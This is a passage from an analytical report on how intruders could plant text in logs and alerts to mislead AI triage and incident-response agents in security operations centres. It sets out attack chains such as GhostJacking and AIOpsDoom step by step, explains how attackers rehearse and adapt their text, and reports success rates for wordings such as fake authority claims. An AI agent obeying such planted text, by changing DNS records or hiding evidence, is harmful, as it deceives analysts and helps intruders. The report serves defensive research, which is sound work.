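Sometimes an intruder only needs to delay the investigation. As Bianco notes, a model's refusals can slow or halt an investigation, and the attacker may finish in the time it takes to pass the case to a person. Kohgadai reports that an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up, and that a thorough investigation takes another 75. Google's triage agent finishes within minutes. A refusal that sends an alert back to the human queue could therefore give an intruder around two extra hours in an average security operations center.

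Criminal intruders can do a lot in that time. They take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they control to another, according to a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that Kohgadai cites. The delay is shorter where analysts are quick, and the median alert waits only 23 minutes. The delay disappears if the SOC treats a refusal as urgent.

In many SOCs, though, intruders already benefit from alerts that nobody investigates. The average organisation leaves about 28 per cent of its alerts uninvestigated according to Kohgadai, while Kelly gives Dropzone AI's figure as 55 per cent. An intruder gains nothing by planting text in an alert that nobody reads. When a SOC has a model investigate every alert, intruders lose the benefit of being ignored, and misleading the model becomes one way to regain it. So the spread of defensive models creates part of the incentive to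 attack them, even where the defender is better off overall.

### Which intruders have the most reason to try

Intruders differ in how often they can reuse a piece of text, how long they need to stay hidden and how much they lose if discovered. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following comparison is a judgement based on how each group operates.

| Intruder | Reuse of one text | Patience | Cost of exposure |
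|---|---|---|---|
| Mass malware seller | Very high, across many buyers and victims | Low for any one victim | Low per victim, but one detection rule can catch many copies |
| Supply-chain attacker | High, since one package can reach many organisations | Hours or days, until the package is removed | Usually a package and the account that published it |
| Ransomware crew | Moderate, across successive victims | Usually hours to weeks | One large payment, if it comes before the crew is ready |
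| State espionage group | Low when it tailors tools to a target | Months or years | Access, tools and perhaps its anonymity |

Intruders who reuse the text spread the work of writing and testing it over many attempts, and the way SOCs buy AI encourages reuse. Crowley found that 38 per cent use vendors' AI products without customising them. Kohgadai found that 46 per cent of the teams that tried to build their own had abandoned it, replaced it or never got it into use. According to Darktrace, 85 per cent of security professionals prefer to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service, in which an outside provider does the work for many customers. Text that misleads one customer's model may therefore mislead another's. Sharing products also helps defenders, because a vendor that spots the text once can protect everyone who uses the product.

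Mass malware sellers benefit most from reusing the text, but they should expect somebody to find it eventually. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the text, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent copies will expose it. The text's value to the seller depends on how many extra victims it brings in before then and how easily someone can reword it afterwards.

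In an August 2026 analysis of logs that attackers had left behind, Cisco Talos describes a bulk-mail operator with tens of millions of contact records who rotated five subject lines and compared how many messages were delivered and opened. At that scale, even a small improvement is worth having. A malware seller who worked at a similar scale and compared variants the same way could profit from text that gets past a defending model one time in a hundred. A seller may even profit from text that never works, if buyers will pay for "AI evasion" they can't check.

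Supply-chain attackers perhaps have the clearest incentive, because scanners will soon read a new package and it only has to go undetected until enough people have installed it. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a planted header that could make a scanner refuse or reach a verdict too early, if the scanner feeds the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Ordinary detection rules still work on such a file, so the header helps only against scanners that rely mainly on the model. But if those rules catch the package, the attacker usually loses something easy to replace, and the header took almost no effort to add. The Hades packages are consistent with such low effort, as their author combined two conflicting aims.

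A ransomware crew has more at stake in each intrusion, but it needs to stay hidden only until it has copied or encrypted the victim's data. Then it reveals itself to demand payment. Exposure could lose it the whole payment in the first hour but does little harm in the last few minutes, so the crew has most reason to plant text late, when even a short delay helps and the SOC may be about to notice anyway. It would also gain more than most intruders from turning an agent against the administrators, though only about 5 per cent of Kohgadai's respondents let AI take the medium-risk actions that this might require.

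Espionage groups seem to have the least reason to try. A group that has spent months getting into a ministry could lose that access, and tools it uses elsewhere, if an analyst notices one strange sentence it planted. If exposure would do the group ten times as much harm as the text could do it good, planting the text is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 1 per cent, or below 0.2 per cent if a model seldom decides the case. Yet two of the best-documented attempts come from state-linked groups.

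UAC-0099 may have risked using its comment because it was early in the attack, before it had much access to lose. This explanation fits Gaslight less well, because its author put the fake system messages inside the program that controls the victim's Mac. But the author may have reasoned that anyone who had got far enough into the program to read those messages would already suspect it. If so, the messages added little risk of exposure, and even a small chance of stopping an automated analysis made them worth including.

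## What can an intruder learn and test in advance?

In that calculation, it is hard for an intruder to know the chance that a model reads the text and decides the case (q) and the chance that the text steers the model (s). The intruder can estimate q better by studying the target beforehand, and s better by rehearsing, which means trying the text on a similar model first. Rehearsal can also raise s, because the intruder can discard any wording that fails.

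### What an outsider can see

Companies reveal some of their security products to anyone who looks. The domain name system (DNS), the public directory that turns web addresses into network addresses, often shows which provider filters a company's email and which one screens visitors to its website. Many online services ask new customers to prove they own a domain by adding a DNS record, which can keep identifying the service for years. Job advertisements for SOC analysts list the products applicants should know, and vendors publish case studies about named customers.

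An intruder can learn much of the detail from the vendor's documentation. Google's public pages on its triage agent explain which logs it handles, how long it waits before starting and what form its verdict takes. An intruder who sees Google's platform mentioned in a company's job advertisement can read these pages without sending anything to that company's network. The pages don't show whether a particular customer has switched the agent on, or what that customer's playbooks do with a verdict.

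Sometimes a website also gives outsiders a way to write to the company's records. Developers use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their applications. An application needs a key called a DSN (data source name) to send a report. If the application runs in a visitor's browser, the key has to be in the page's source code, where anyone can read it. Sentry intends the key to be public, because it lets people submit reports but not read them. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against hijacked AI agents, found nearly 2,400 such keys. Tenet also found more than 2,700 similar keys for Datadog, a service that monitors applications and servers. Each key shows which product an organisation uses and lets an outsider put text into that product.

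Criminals already search the web on a much larger scale than this. According to one operator's notes in the logs that Cisco Talos recovered, the operator was searching a list of 90 million web addresses for vulnerable sites with credentials to steal. An automated attack toolkit called Hephaestus gathered information about its victims from leaked-data collections, internet scanning services and threat-intelligence providers. Talos doesn't report that either operation looked for defensive models, but people with these tools could find exposed keys with little extra work.

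The exact model behind a product is harder to identify. A technique called LLMmap sends an application a few carefully chosen questions and recognises the model from its answers. Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026) lists it in the category for AI security research. But a SOC's model gives its answers to an analyst, so an outsider will usually learn more from the vendor's marketing.

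### How a blocked request reaches an agent

In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* showed how an outsider could use a public Sentry key to take over a programmer's AI agent, an attack it calls Agentjacking. The attacker submits a fake error report containing a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a programmer later asks a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It then follows the false advice and runs the attacker's code with the programmer's permissions. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85 per cent success rate in controlled tests and says that agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data.

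Those were coding agents, and their users had asked them to fix something. GhostJacking, which Tenet presented at the DEF CON 34 conference on 9 August, is closer to the work of a SOC. One version begins with the firewall that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, places in front of its customers' websites. It has four steps, as SC Media and SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describe them:

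1. The attacker sends the website a request that the firewall will block, with planted text in the browser identifier.
2. Cloudflare blocks the request and logs it word for word.
3. An analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, and the agent retrieves the log.
4. The agent takes the planted text for a security scanner's finding, "fixes" the problem by changing the company's DNS records, and reports it as resolved.

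Visitors to the website, and the company's email, then go to a machine that the attacker controls. The firewall blocks the request as intended, but the agent reads the text in the firewall's record of it. Tenet reports that the attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models. In another version, the attacker uses a Datadog key to plant a fake urgent alert, which an agent reads when an engineer asks it to check for errors.

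The figure of nine in ten comes from a setup that favored the attacker. The agent could read Cloudflare's logs and change its settings, and someone had asked it to review the events that contained the text. Tenet wrote the text for that setup and has a commercial interest in showing that the attack works. An agent with read-only access could not have changed the DNS records, though it could still have given the analyst a false account of the request. Tenet expects the same weakness wherever an agent reads outside data and can also act on it. One of its examples is an agent that connects Splunk, which many SOCs use to collect logs, to a system for building software.

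### What the exposure figures cover

Reports of Tenet's work give very different numbers of organisations at risk, and the figures cover different things. SC Media gives 48, Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) gives 2,388, and Hayes's *The Architecture of Failure* (2026) gives more than 15,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) describes half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, as vulnerable.

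| Figure | Reported by | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 organisations | SC Media | A "potentially susceptible" connection between an agent and Cloudflare | What the agent may change, and whether anyone asks it to review blocked requests |
| 2,388 organisations | Hackread | A Sentry key that outsiders can find | Whether any agent reads the error reports |
| More than 100 organisations | Hackread | An agent that ran Tenet's harmless test code | How many organisations Tenet tried |
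| More than 15,000 organisations | Hayes | An estimate of exposure through Cloudflare | How anyone arrived at it |
| Half of the Fortune 500 | Infosecurity Magazine | Apparently, use of Cloudflare (42 per cent) or Datadog (48 per cent) | Whether these companies connect an agent to either product |

The last row wrongly equates having a product with having a vulnerable agent. If 42 per cent of the Fortune 500 use Cloudflare, 210 companies do. Tenet confirmed a potentially susceptible setup at six Fortune 500 companies, or about 3 per cent of the 210. The true share could be much higher, because Tenet found "at least" six and an outsider can't see most internal connections. But the published figures don't show that it is close to 100 per cent.

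The estimate of 15,000 is the weakest of the five. Hayes also gives 27 per cent of the Fortune 1000, or about 270 companies. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) attributes that share to connections between agents and Cloudflare. Neither article explains the method. Hayes's was online the day before Tenet's talk, so the number may come from advance publicity. Both appeared on Forkast, a news site that labels each writer a "Forkast mind", and software may have written them. Until Tenet publishes a method, 48 is the better figure for organisations with the kind of connection GhostJacking needs.

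For Agentjacking, the best evidence of working agents is that agents ran the test code at more than 100 organisations. If all of those organisations had exposed keys, they would make up about 4 per cent of the 2,388. That percentage is not a success rate, because Tenet may have sent reports to only some of the 2,388, and some agents may not have read theirs before the test ended on 17 June. Multiplying 2,388 by the 85 per cent from controlled tests would not give the number of likely victims either, because those tests began with an agent already connected to Sentry. Most of the 2,388 organisations are not especially prominent. According to Callahan, only 71 own one of the million most popular websites.

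An intruder may not need better figures than these. Someone who can send the same report to 2,388 organisations at almost no cost has no reason to find out first which ones use an agent, and 100 compromised companies would be a very good return. The difference between using a product and having a vulnerable agent matters much more to an intruder with a single target. A Sentry key on that target's website shows that planted text could reach Sentry, but not that an agent would read it.

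### What a foothold adds

An intruder who already controls one computer inside the network can learn much more. The list of running programs usually shows which endpoint detection and response (EDR) product protects the machine. EDR software records behaviour on each computer and can block it. Intruders look for security software so routinely that MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of their methods, has a separate entry for this search. They may also find the SOC's playbooks on an internal website, or old alerts with a model's summaries attached in a ticketing system. An agent's configuration files list the tools it can use, and its written instructions may be in the same folder.

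The agent's past conversations could be even more useful to an intruder. Talos was able to study how criminals use AI because programs such as Claude Code and Codex keep a log of prompts on the computer where they run. They keep the same kind of log for an analyst who uses them. An intruder who reached the analyst's computer could read how the analyst words requests and how the agent handles them, then use that to tailor planted text.

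Intruders can also watch how the SOC responds. They might set off a minor alert from a machine they are willing to lose and time what happens next. If the SOC blocks the machine within a few minutes, the response is probably at least partly automated, though the automation need not be a language model. Silence is harder to interpret, because the model may have closed the alert, an analyst may have dismissed it, or nobody may have looked. This makes it much harder to improve planted text on a live target, since the intruder can't tell whether the text worked or made no difference.

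An intruder can get around this handicap by planting text that makes an agent contact the intruder's server. Tenet's test code worked in much this way, showing that an agent had read the report and acted on it. A criminal could use a harmless request of this kind to find networks with a responsive agent, then return later with a harmful one. Tenet advises organisations to deny their agents outbound network access by default. This would block downloads and the sending of stolen data, and it would also keep an intruder from learning that a model had read the text.

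Each document an intruder opens and each test alert they trigger while exploring gives the defender another chance to notice them. An outsider learns much less but risks very little.

### Rehearsing in private

Malware writers have tested their files against antivirus products for many years. They could upload a new file to VirusTotal to see which of dozens of products detect it, but VirusTotal shares files with security companies, which can then write rules to detect them. Criminals therefore set up services that return the same kind of verdicts but keep the files private. On AVCheck, one of the largest, a customer could change a file and recheck it until no product caught it. American authorities seized AVCheck's internet domains in May 2025 in an operation with the Dutch and Finnish police. Investigators linked the people who ran AVCheck to services that disguise malware.

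AVCheck was useful because its customers could run the same products as their victims. SentinelOne, the security company whose research group analysed Gaslight, reported in 2025 that some criminals also sold access to EDR products for testing malware, and that a ransomware group called Nitrogen posed as real companies to buy licences. A product's price and its vendor's checks on new customers therefore slow intruders down but don't stop them from getting the product, and there is no obvious reason a SOC agent would be harder to obtain.

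An intruder can do a first rehearsal without the defensive product, because many such products run on a few models that anyone can use. Google, for example, builds its security agents on its own Gemini models, which it also sells to the public. An intruder can write a plausible set of triage instructions, add a realistic alert containing the planted text, and see what verdict the model returns. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, the intruder can do this on a private computer where no provider sees the attempts.

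Repetition is what makes this valuable. Suppose that a given wording has only a 1 per cent chance of being one that works. An intruder who tries 300 different wordings then has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The other 299 would appear in the defender's logs on a live network, but nobody sees them in a rehearsal. A language model may also give different answers to the same text, so the intruder has to run a promising text many times before relying on it. In older antivirus testing, the same file normally gets the same verdict until the next update.

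Attackers can now automate much of this work. SecurityWeek describes a laboratory test in which Tenet set one AI session to attack another, with memory turned off so that neither knew about the other. Each refusal revealed something about the wording the target would accept, and the attacking session revised the text until the target carried out the attack. Tenet's account suggests that refusals can help an attacker who can read them. In a SOC, only the defender reads them, so an attacker can use this method in rehearsal but not on the live system.

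### What happens when attackers adapt to a defence

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks, which can be very misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), using attacks designed for each one. The published success rates for attackers were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

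In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed some text, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to propose something better. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario. Two of the defences resemble precautions a SOC might add to its harness. One marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, but attacks that adapted to them succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

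These attackers had better conditions than most intruders will have. They knew how each defence worked, could query it as often as they liked and saw the result every time. The study therefore shows what an intruder could achieve with a faithful copy of the defender's system, but not how well the same text would work against a system the intruder had only guessed at.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a similar case from August 2026, on a smaller scale. Anthropic commissioned a test of Auto Mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces requests for human approval with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then built an attack specifically for this setup, which succeeded about 60 to 80 per cent of the time, although on a small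 sample.

The two results are compatible. If the 72 scenarios had been a random sample of what attackers would try, zero successes would suggest that fewer than about 4 per cent of attackers' scenarios work. But Rehberger chose his scenario deliberately. He studied how the agent behaves when a web page fails to load, then set up his page so that the agent's own attempts to solve the problem led it, step by step, to his code. The page never instructed the agent to do anything harmful, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would have had little to find. An intruder who can rehearse might likewise replace an instruction in a log with a false but ordinary-looking explanation.

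### How far an intruder can trust a rehearsal

A rehearsal is useful only to the extent that the intruder's copy matches the defender's system. The intruder may have the right model but seldom knows its instructions, the other evidence it will receive or the format in which the harness presents that evidence. The vendor may have fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on private examples that may include planted text. The harness might also shorten a long field and cut off an important part of the intruder's text. Documentation and a foothold in the network can fill some of these gaps, and buying the product fills most of them, except for whatever the customer has changed.

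Updates also make rehearsals go out of date. A vendor can replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight without telling outsiders. Sentry added a filter within nine days of Tenet reporting Agentjacking on 3 June, but the filter blocked only a specific piece of text from Tenet's demonstration. Sentry declined to make a deeper change, which it called "technically not defensible". Pasting in Tenet's text would then have failed, but an intruder who checked it first could have reworded it. Small updates like this mainly stop people who copy existing text, which is how FRUITSHELL's comment spread.

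Some products have one model check another's work, which should make an intruder's task harder because the intruder's text has to get past every model. GhostJacking shows how this can fail. In Tenet's Sentry demonstration, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the fake error report and adopted the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. Seer then passed the fix to a coding agent, which trusted it because it came from Seer and ran the attacker's code. A second model gives real protection only if it examines the original evidence and treats the first model's summary as possibly wrong.

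Providers can watch for people who rehearse on their models, but such tests are hard to recognise. A prompt that contains an alert, some planted text and a request for a verdict could come from a criminal or from a security team checking its own product. The providers' safeguards may not be much of an obstacle either. In Talos's logs, most of the actors got help with openly malicious work by claiming that they owned the target or had permission to test it. When one actor's model refused, the actor switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. Intruders who want to avoid monitoring can use an open-weight model, but it may differ from the defender's.

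How much that matters depends on whether planted text transfers, meaning that it works on more than one model. The clearest early evidence comes from jailbreaks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used open-weight models to find strings of near-gibberish that made the models answer forbidden requests. When they tried the strings on commercial models, the strings worked up to 84 per cent of the time on OpenAI's models of that period and 66 per cent on one of Google's, but only 2 per cent on Anthropic's. One possible reason is that the open-weight models had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, and so resembled OpenAI's models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested such strings on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent.

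An attack written in ordinary language may transfer between models better than one written in gibberish, which depends on quirks of a particular model. Hackread reports that Agentjacking worked against Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud systems. All three agents accepted a false repair instruction that looked like part of Sentry's advice. This is consistent with what Ye and colleagues found, that several models judge who is speaking more by a text's style than by its label. However, the three products may not be three independent tests, because Cursor lets users choose among models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the other two.

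An intruder who is unsure of the defender's model can combine the possibilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 40 per cent chance that the rehearsed model is the one in use. The text works 80 per cent of the time on that model and 20 per cent of the time on others:

s = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

If the same intruder's first draft would have worked 10 per cent of the time everywhere, rehearsal has more than quadrupled s. With q at 0.3 and the gain from success equal to the loss from exposure, as in the earlier example, the highest acceptable chance of exposure rises from 3 to about 13 per cent. Differences between the two harnesses would undo part of that improvement, but an imperfect rehearsal is still worth a few hours to anyone who plans to use the text more than once.

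### What criminals are known to be doing

Criminals clearly have the skills and tools for rehearsal, but there is little evidence that they use them against defensive models. Talos sorts the activity in its recovered logs into three categories, none of which is misleading a defender's model: writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and looking for vulnerabilities. In one session, a model refused to send false events to a Sentry project, the same route used in Agentjacking, but Talos does not indicate that the user wanted an AI agent to read them.

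The logs come from people who carelessly left them behind, so Talos's collection would not include someone who rehearsed planted text on a private machine and kept it secure. Talos also found habits that would help someone plant text. One fraudster saved a claim of authorisation in the model's long-term memory, so that every later session would begin by accepting it. The people behind Hephaestus worded their agents' tasks in neutral terms to avoid refusals. When a firewall blocked another operator's tool, the AI model running the tool changed its requests to look like normal traffic. These people were trying to make their own models do what they wanted, but they were also learning which claims and phrasings models accept.

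Two reports from the summer of 2026 point to more direct interest. ADGM, the international financial centre in Abu Dhabi, listed indirect prompt injection campaigns against "AI-driven workflows" in a threat newsletter of 9 July. It rated them medium and a ransomware campaign on the same list high. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on 13 August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on AI agents. Both descriptions are broad enough to cover shopping assistants and email agents, which can give a criminal money or data directly. Tools built for those targets could make it easier to attack a SOC later, since much of the work of writing and testing the injected text is the same.

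The planted text found in real malware shows few signs of having been tested in advance. Skynet's text failed on both models that Check Point Research tried, and its author could have discovered this in minutes with an ordinary chatbot account. A few trial runs would probably have exposed the conflict between the Hades script's two aims. The nine scripts with FRUITSHELL's comment repeat it exactly, although anyone testing it would have had reason to change the wording. Gaslight's text, which imitates the way a harness marks its messages, is the most likely exception.

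## How often does planted text work when the intruder cannot see the system?

Even an intruder who has rehearsed on the right model can fail, because the defender's setup also affects how the model reacts. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026), Nakajima tried planted text on one model 50 times with each of four requests that an analyst might make. The text never worked with the most formal request and worked every time with two of the others. An intruder normally cannot see the analyst's request.

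### What the defender's setup hides

An intruder usually can't see the analyst's request, which fields reach the model, where the harness cuts or cleans them, what form the answer must take, or who checks it. Any of these can make the planted text fail.

The harness determines which parts of a record the model receives. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes a triage system that copies chosen fields from each alert into a fixed template, so text planted in any other field never reaches the model. Other systems store the logs and retrieve only the records that seem most relevant to the analyst's question. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured retrieval separately. Text disguised as a security event never reached the model from a batch of 50 records but always did from a batch of 100, a difference an intruder could hardly have predicted.

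Planted text can also change before it reaches the model. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends limiting the length of every field that outsiders supply, marking where the field begins and ends, and escaping it (rewriting characters such as brackets so that they lose any special meaning). A length limit can cut off a planted instruction, and escaping mainly makes text that imitates the structure around it less effective.

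Planted text has to fit what the analyst asks the model to do. An analyst might give a model the same log and ask it to list failed logins, summarise the day's events or repair a fault. A false repair instruction may look natural in the answer to a repair request but out of place in a list of logins or a summary.

Some systems accept only a short label or a completed form from the model. If the planted text tells the model to write a reassuring sentence, the answer may have no place for it. The form in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* also has a field for reporting injection attempts, which prompts the model to check every alert for them.

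A second component may catch a mistake made by the first. In the improved triage agent that Tsegai and colleagues built, one component proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third weighs both against the evidence and can request more evidence. But they designed this process to prevent poor investigations, and their results don't show how well it resists planted text.

### How the analyst's request changes the result

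Nakajima, who responds to security incidents at the Japanese company NTT DATA, presented his tests at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026. He tested agents for digital forensics and incident response, the work of establishing what an intruder did on a computer. The agent he tested could query Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from an organisation's machines. Nakajima assumed that the intruder already controlled a Windows machine, had created a scheduled task, which tells Windows to start a program at a set time, and had planted text in the task's settings.

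Velociraptor's results reach the agent in JSON, a format that uses brackets and quotation marks to separate pieces of data. Engineers often assume that this structure protects a model from planted instructions. Nakajima's text imitated the end of the data, followed by a fake order from an administrator to ignore the task and report that the scan had found nothing.

He ran four requests 50 times each on four models, for 800 trials in all. The requests became more casual from A to D. Request A set out steps, listed suspicious signs to look for and required an answer in an exact JSON format. Request D was for a quick look and a one-sentence impression. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the planted text produced the result the attacker wanted.

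| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exact form | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| B: concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 100% | 34% |
| C: brief review | 34% | 72% | 100% | 96% |
| D: casual question | 0% | 88% | 98% | 74% |

The planted text worked in 381 of the 800 trials, or 48 per cent, but few of the individual results are close to that average. The request given to the model, which the intruder never sees, can decide whether the text works. Across the four models, the text worked in an average of 3 per cent of trials with request A and 62.5 per cent with the other requests. With Qwen3, the success rate varied by almost 100 percentage points depending on the request.

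A more casual request doesn't always help the intruder. Moving from C to the more casual D lowered the success rate on gpt-oss-120B from 96 to 74 per cent, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34 per cent to zero. An intruder who learned that a SOC's analysts write informally would still need to know which model it uses, and to have tested the planted text with requests worded much like theirs.

Nakajima attributes the low rates to the exact form, which leaves little room to change the answer or divert the task. But request A also differed from D in specifying what to look for and in including a sample answer with a verdict of "suspicious", which may have biased the models towards that verdict. The planted text also dictated a whole sentence, whereas an intruder who guessed the form could ask for the value that means harmless. Even without such a change, zero successes in 50 trials is compatible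 with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

Nakajima also demonstrated text that made the agent flag a legitimate Windows task as malicious, and text that made it run the intruder's commands, but he measured only how often the agent hid the malicious task. Restricting the agent's permissions prevents it from running those commands, but does not stop it from hiding evidence or flagging the wrong task. He recommends that a person use a checklist to review whether each of the agent's answers follows the required form, contains suspicious commands or goes beyond the expected subject. A well-formed but false report that a machine is clean would pass all three checks, so the reviewer also needs to look at the scheduled tasks.

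### Which kinds of text survive a defence

Nakajima varied the request but kept the aim of the planted text the same, whereas Pandey and Bhujang varied the text, the defence and the model's task. For each combination, they generated 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of which described attacks. They planted the text in one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field of each attack entry. The model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, had to sort the entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

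The researchers compared four setups. The simplest only told the model its role and gave it the logs. The second labelled each field and warned that its contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the strictest kept the labels but replaced the filter with a fixed set of permitted answers. Across all tasks and kinds of text, the planted text's average success rate fell from 26.6 per cent in the simplest setup to 17.3 per cent with labels, 13.2 per cent with the filter and 11.8 per cent with fixed answers.

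The averages conceal large differences between kinds of text, as these results for two of the tasks show.

| Kind of planted text | Sorting, simplest setup | Sorting, fixed answers | Summary, simplest setup | Summary, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% |
| Imitation of the end of the log and a verdict | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
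| Order made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Direct orders never got an attack labelled harmless in any of the four setups, though they spoiled up to 15 per cent of the summaries. The text in Skynet, which failed on both models that Check Point Research tried, was also a direct order. An intruder who had read about these results would instead use a false claim of authority or imitate the log's structure. For those two methods, the average success rate across all three tasks falls from about 51 per cent in the simplest setup to 24 per cent with fixed answers. Both figures are roughly twice the published averages.

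Fixed answers protected the model less here than in Nakajima's tests. False claims of authority misled the model in 15 per cent of sorting cases with labels alone, but in 33 per cent when fixed answers were added. Pandey and Bhujang applied the restriction after the model had read the false claim and written its answer, and "benign" was one of the permitted answers. A strict form can block unwanted sentences, but the model can still choose the wrong answer. So an intruder who knew that a SOC required fixed answers still couldn't tell whether to expect a success rate near zero or near a third.

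Summaries were much easier to spoil. In the simplest setup, text that imitated the end of the log succeeded in 96 per cent of cases. In most of these, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, without explicitly labelling it harmless.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator of the model based on earlier published research. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92 per cent of the time in the simplest setup, but the real rate was zero. An intruder who relies on old advice about wording could be just as wrong.

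Their rates are for one small model from 2024. The model also always received the planted text whole, because the tests left out the cutting and reformatting that real logs go through. A real pipeline might distort the text enough to spoil an attack, or add structure that makes an imitation more convincing.

### What an agent may do with the text

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that look for faults in cloud systems by reading logs. Shah planted 32 texts in realistic cloud records, most of them disguised as ordinary repair advice, and ran each one five times on eight models. An attack counted as successful if the first dangerous command the agent tried to run exactly matched the planted one.

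When the agents had permission to fix problems, the success rate ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o were both slightly above 50 per cent. Shah then told the agents to investigate and report but not to fix anything. Under that instruction, the rate was below 2 per cent for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30 per cent of trials.

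As in Nakajima's tests, a sentence that the intruder couldn't see removed most of the danger. But Shah counted only commands. If an agent obeyed the instruction not to act but repeated the intruder's false advice in its report, the attempt would count as a failure, even though that report might be enough for an intruder who wants to mislead an analyst.

Disguise also affected whether planted text worked. GPT-4o resisted one obvious planted order in all five trials but obeyed a disguised one, which cited a made-up procedure number, in all five. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions detected one of the 32 texts, and Google's detected none. Both detected the same texts when Shah presented them outside a log. Disguising orders as repair advice helps an intruder who can't see the system, because such advice looks normal in many kinds of log and writing it takes little knowledge of the harness.

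Models that notice planted text may still run dangerous commands because of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the text in 72 per cent of trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19 per cent. It ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted text probably did influence it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 16 per cent of trials with planted text and 18 per cent of those without, so its rate isn't good evidence that planted text affected its other commands.

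### Planting text in many fields at once

An intruder who doesn't know which field of a web request the model reads can easily use a program to put the same text in every field. If each of ten fields has an independent 20 per cent chance of reaching the model, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2026), automated this approach in a tool called AIOpsDoom. AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, means using AI to diagnose and repair faults in an organisation's systems. The attacker can reach the target's public website but knows nothing about its agent, model or logging. The attack works as follows:

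1. A crawler goes through the website and collects the addresses and forms that accept input.
2. A fuzzer, a program that sends malformed input to provoke errors, puts the planted text in parameters, cookies and other parts of each request. It also asks for pages that don't exist.
3. The website logs the errors and often copies what the visitor sent, including the planted text.
4. The burst of errors raises an alert, and the agent starts reading the logs to find the cause.
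5. The planted text offers a plausible but false cause and a harmful repair, such as installing software from a source the attacker controls.

The attacker never learns which request delivered the text. In one run on a social-network application, 120 requests produced 29 log entries or other records containing it. An online shop produced only 5.5 such records per 100 requests. Even at that rate, 50 requests would have a 94 per cent chance of delivering the text at least once, assuming each request's chance is independent.

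Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials, covering three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The agent recommended or carried out the harmful repair in 90 per cent of them. The rate was lowest, at 82 per cent, for a hotel-booking application that recorded only web addresses from visitors, where encoding distorted the text. In a further 15 trials, the agent inspected the system without an alert to prompt it, and the attack succeeded in 11.

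When the researchers replaced the false explanation with ten standard prompt-injection phrases, every attempt failed, even against the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised the records as malicious in just over half of those runs. GhostJacking also gives the agent an apparent reason to act, by presenting its text as a security scanner's finding.

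The 90 per cent figure does not apply directly to a SOC. The AIOps agent was investigating errors that the attacker had caused, and its job was to recommend a repair. A SOC agent has to decide whether someone is attacking, and hundreds of malformed requests are themselves a sign of attack. Pasquini and colleagues expect their method to work against SOC agents, which read similar records, but leave testing this to later research.

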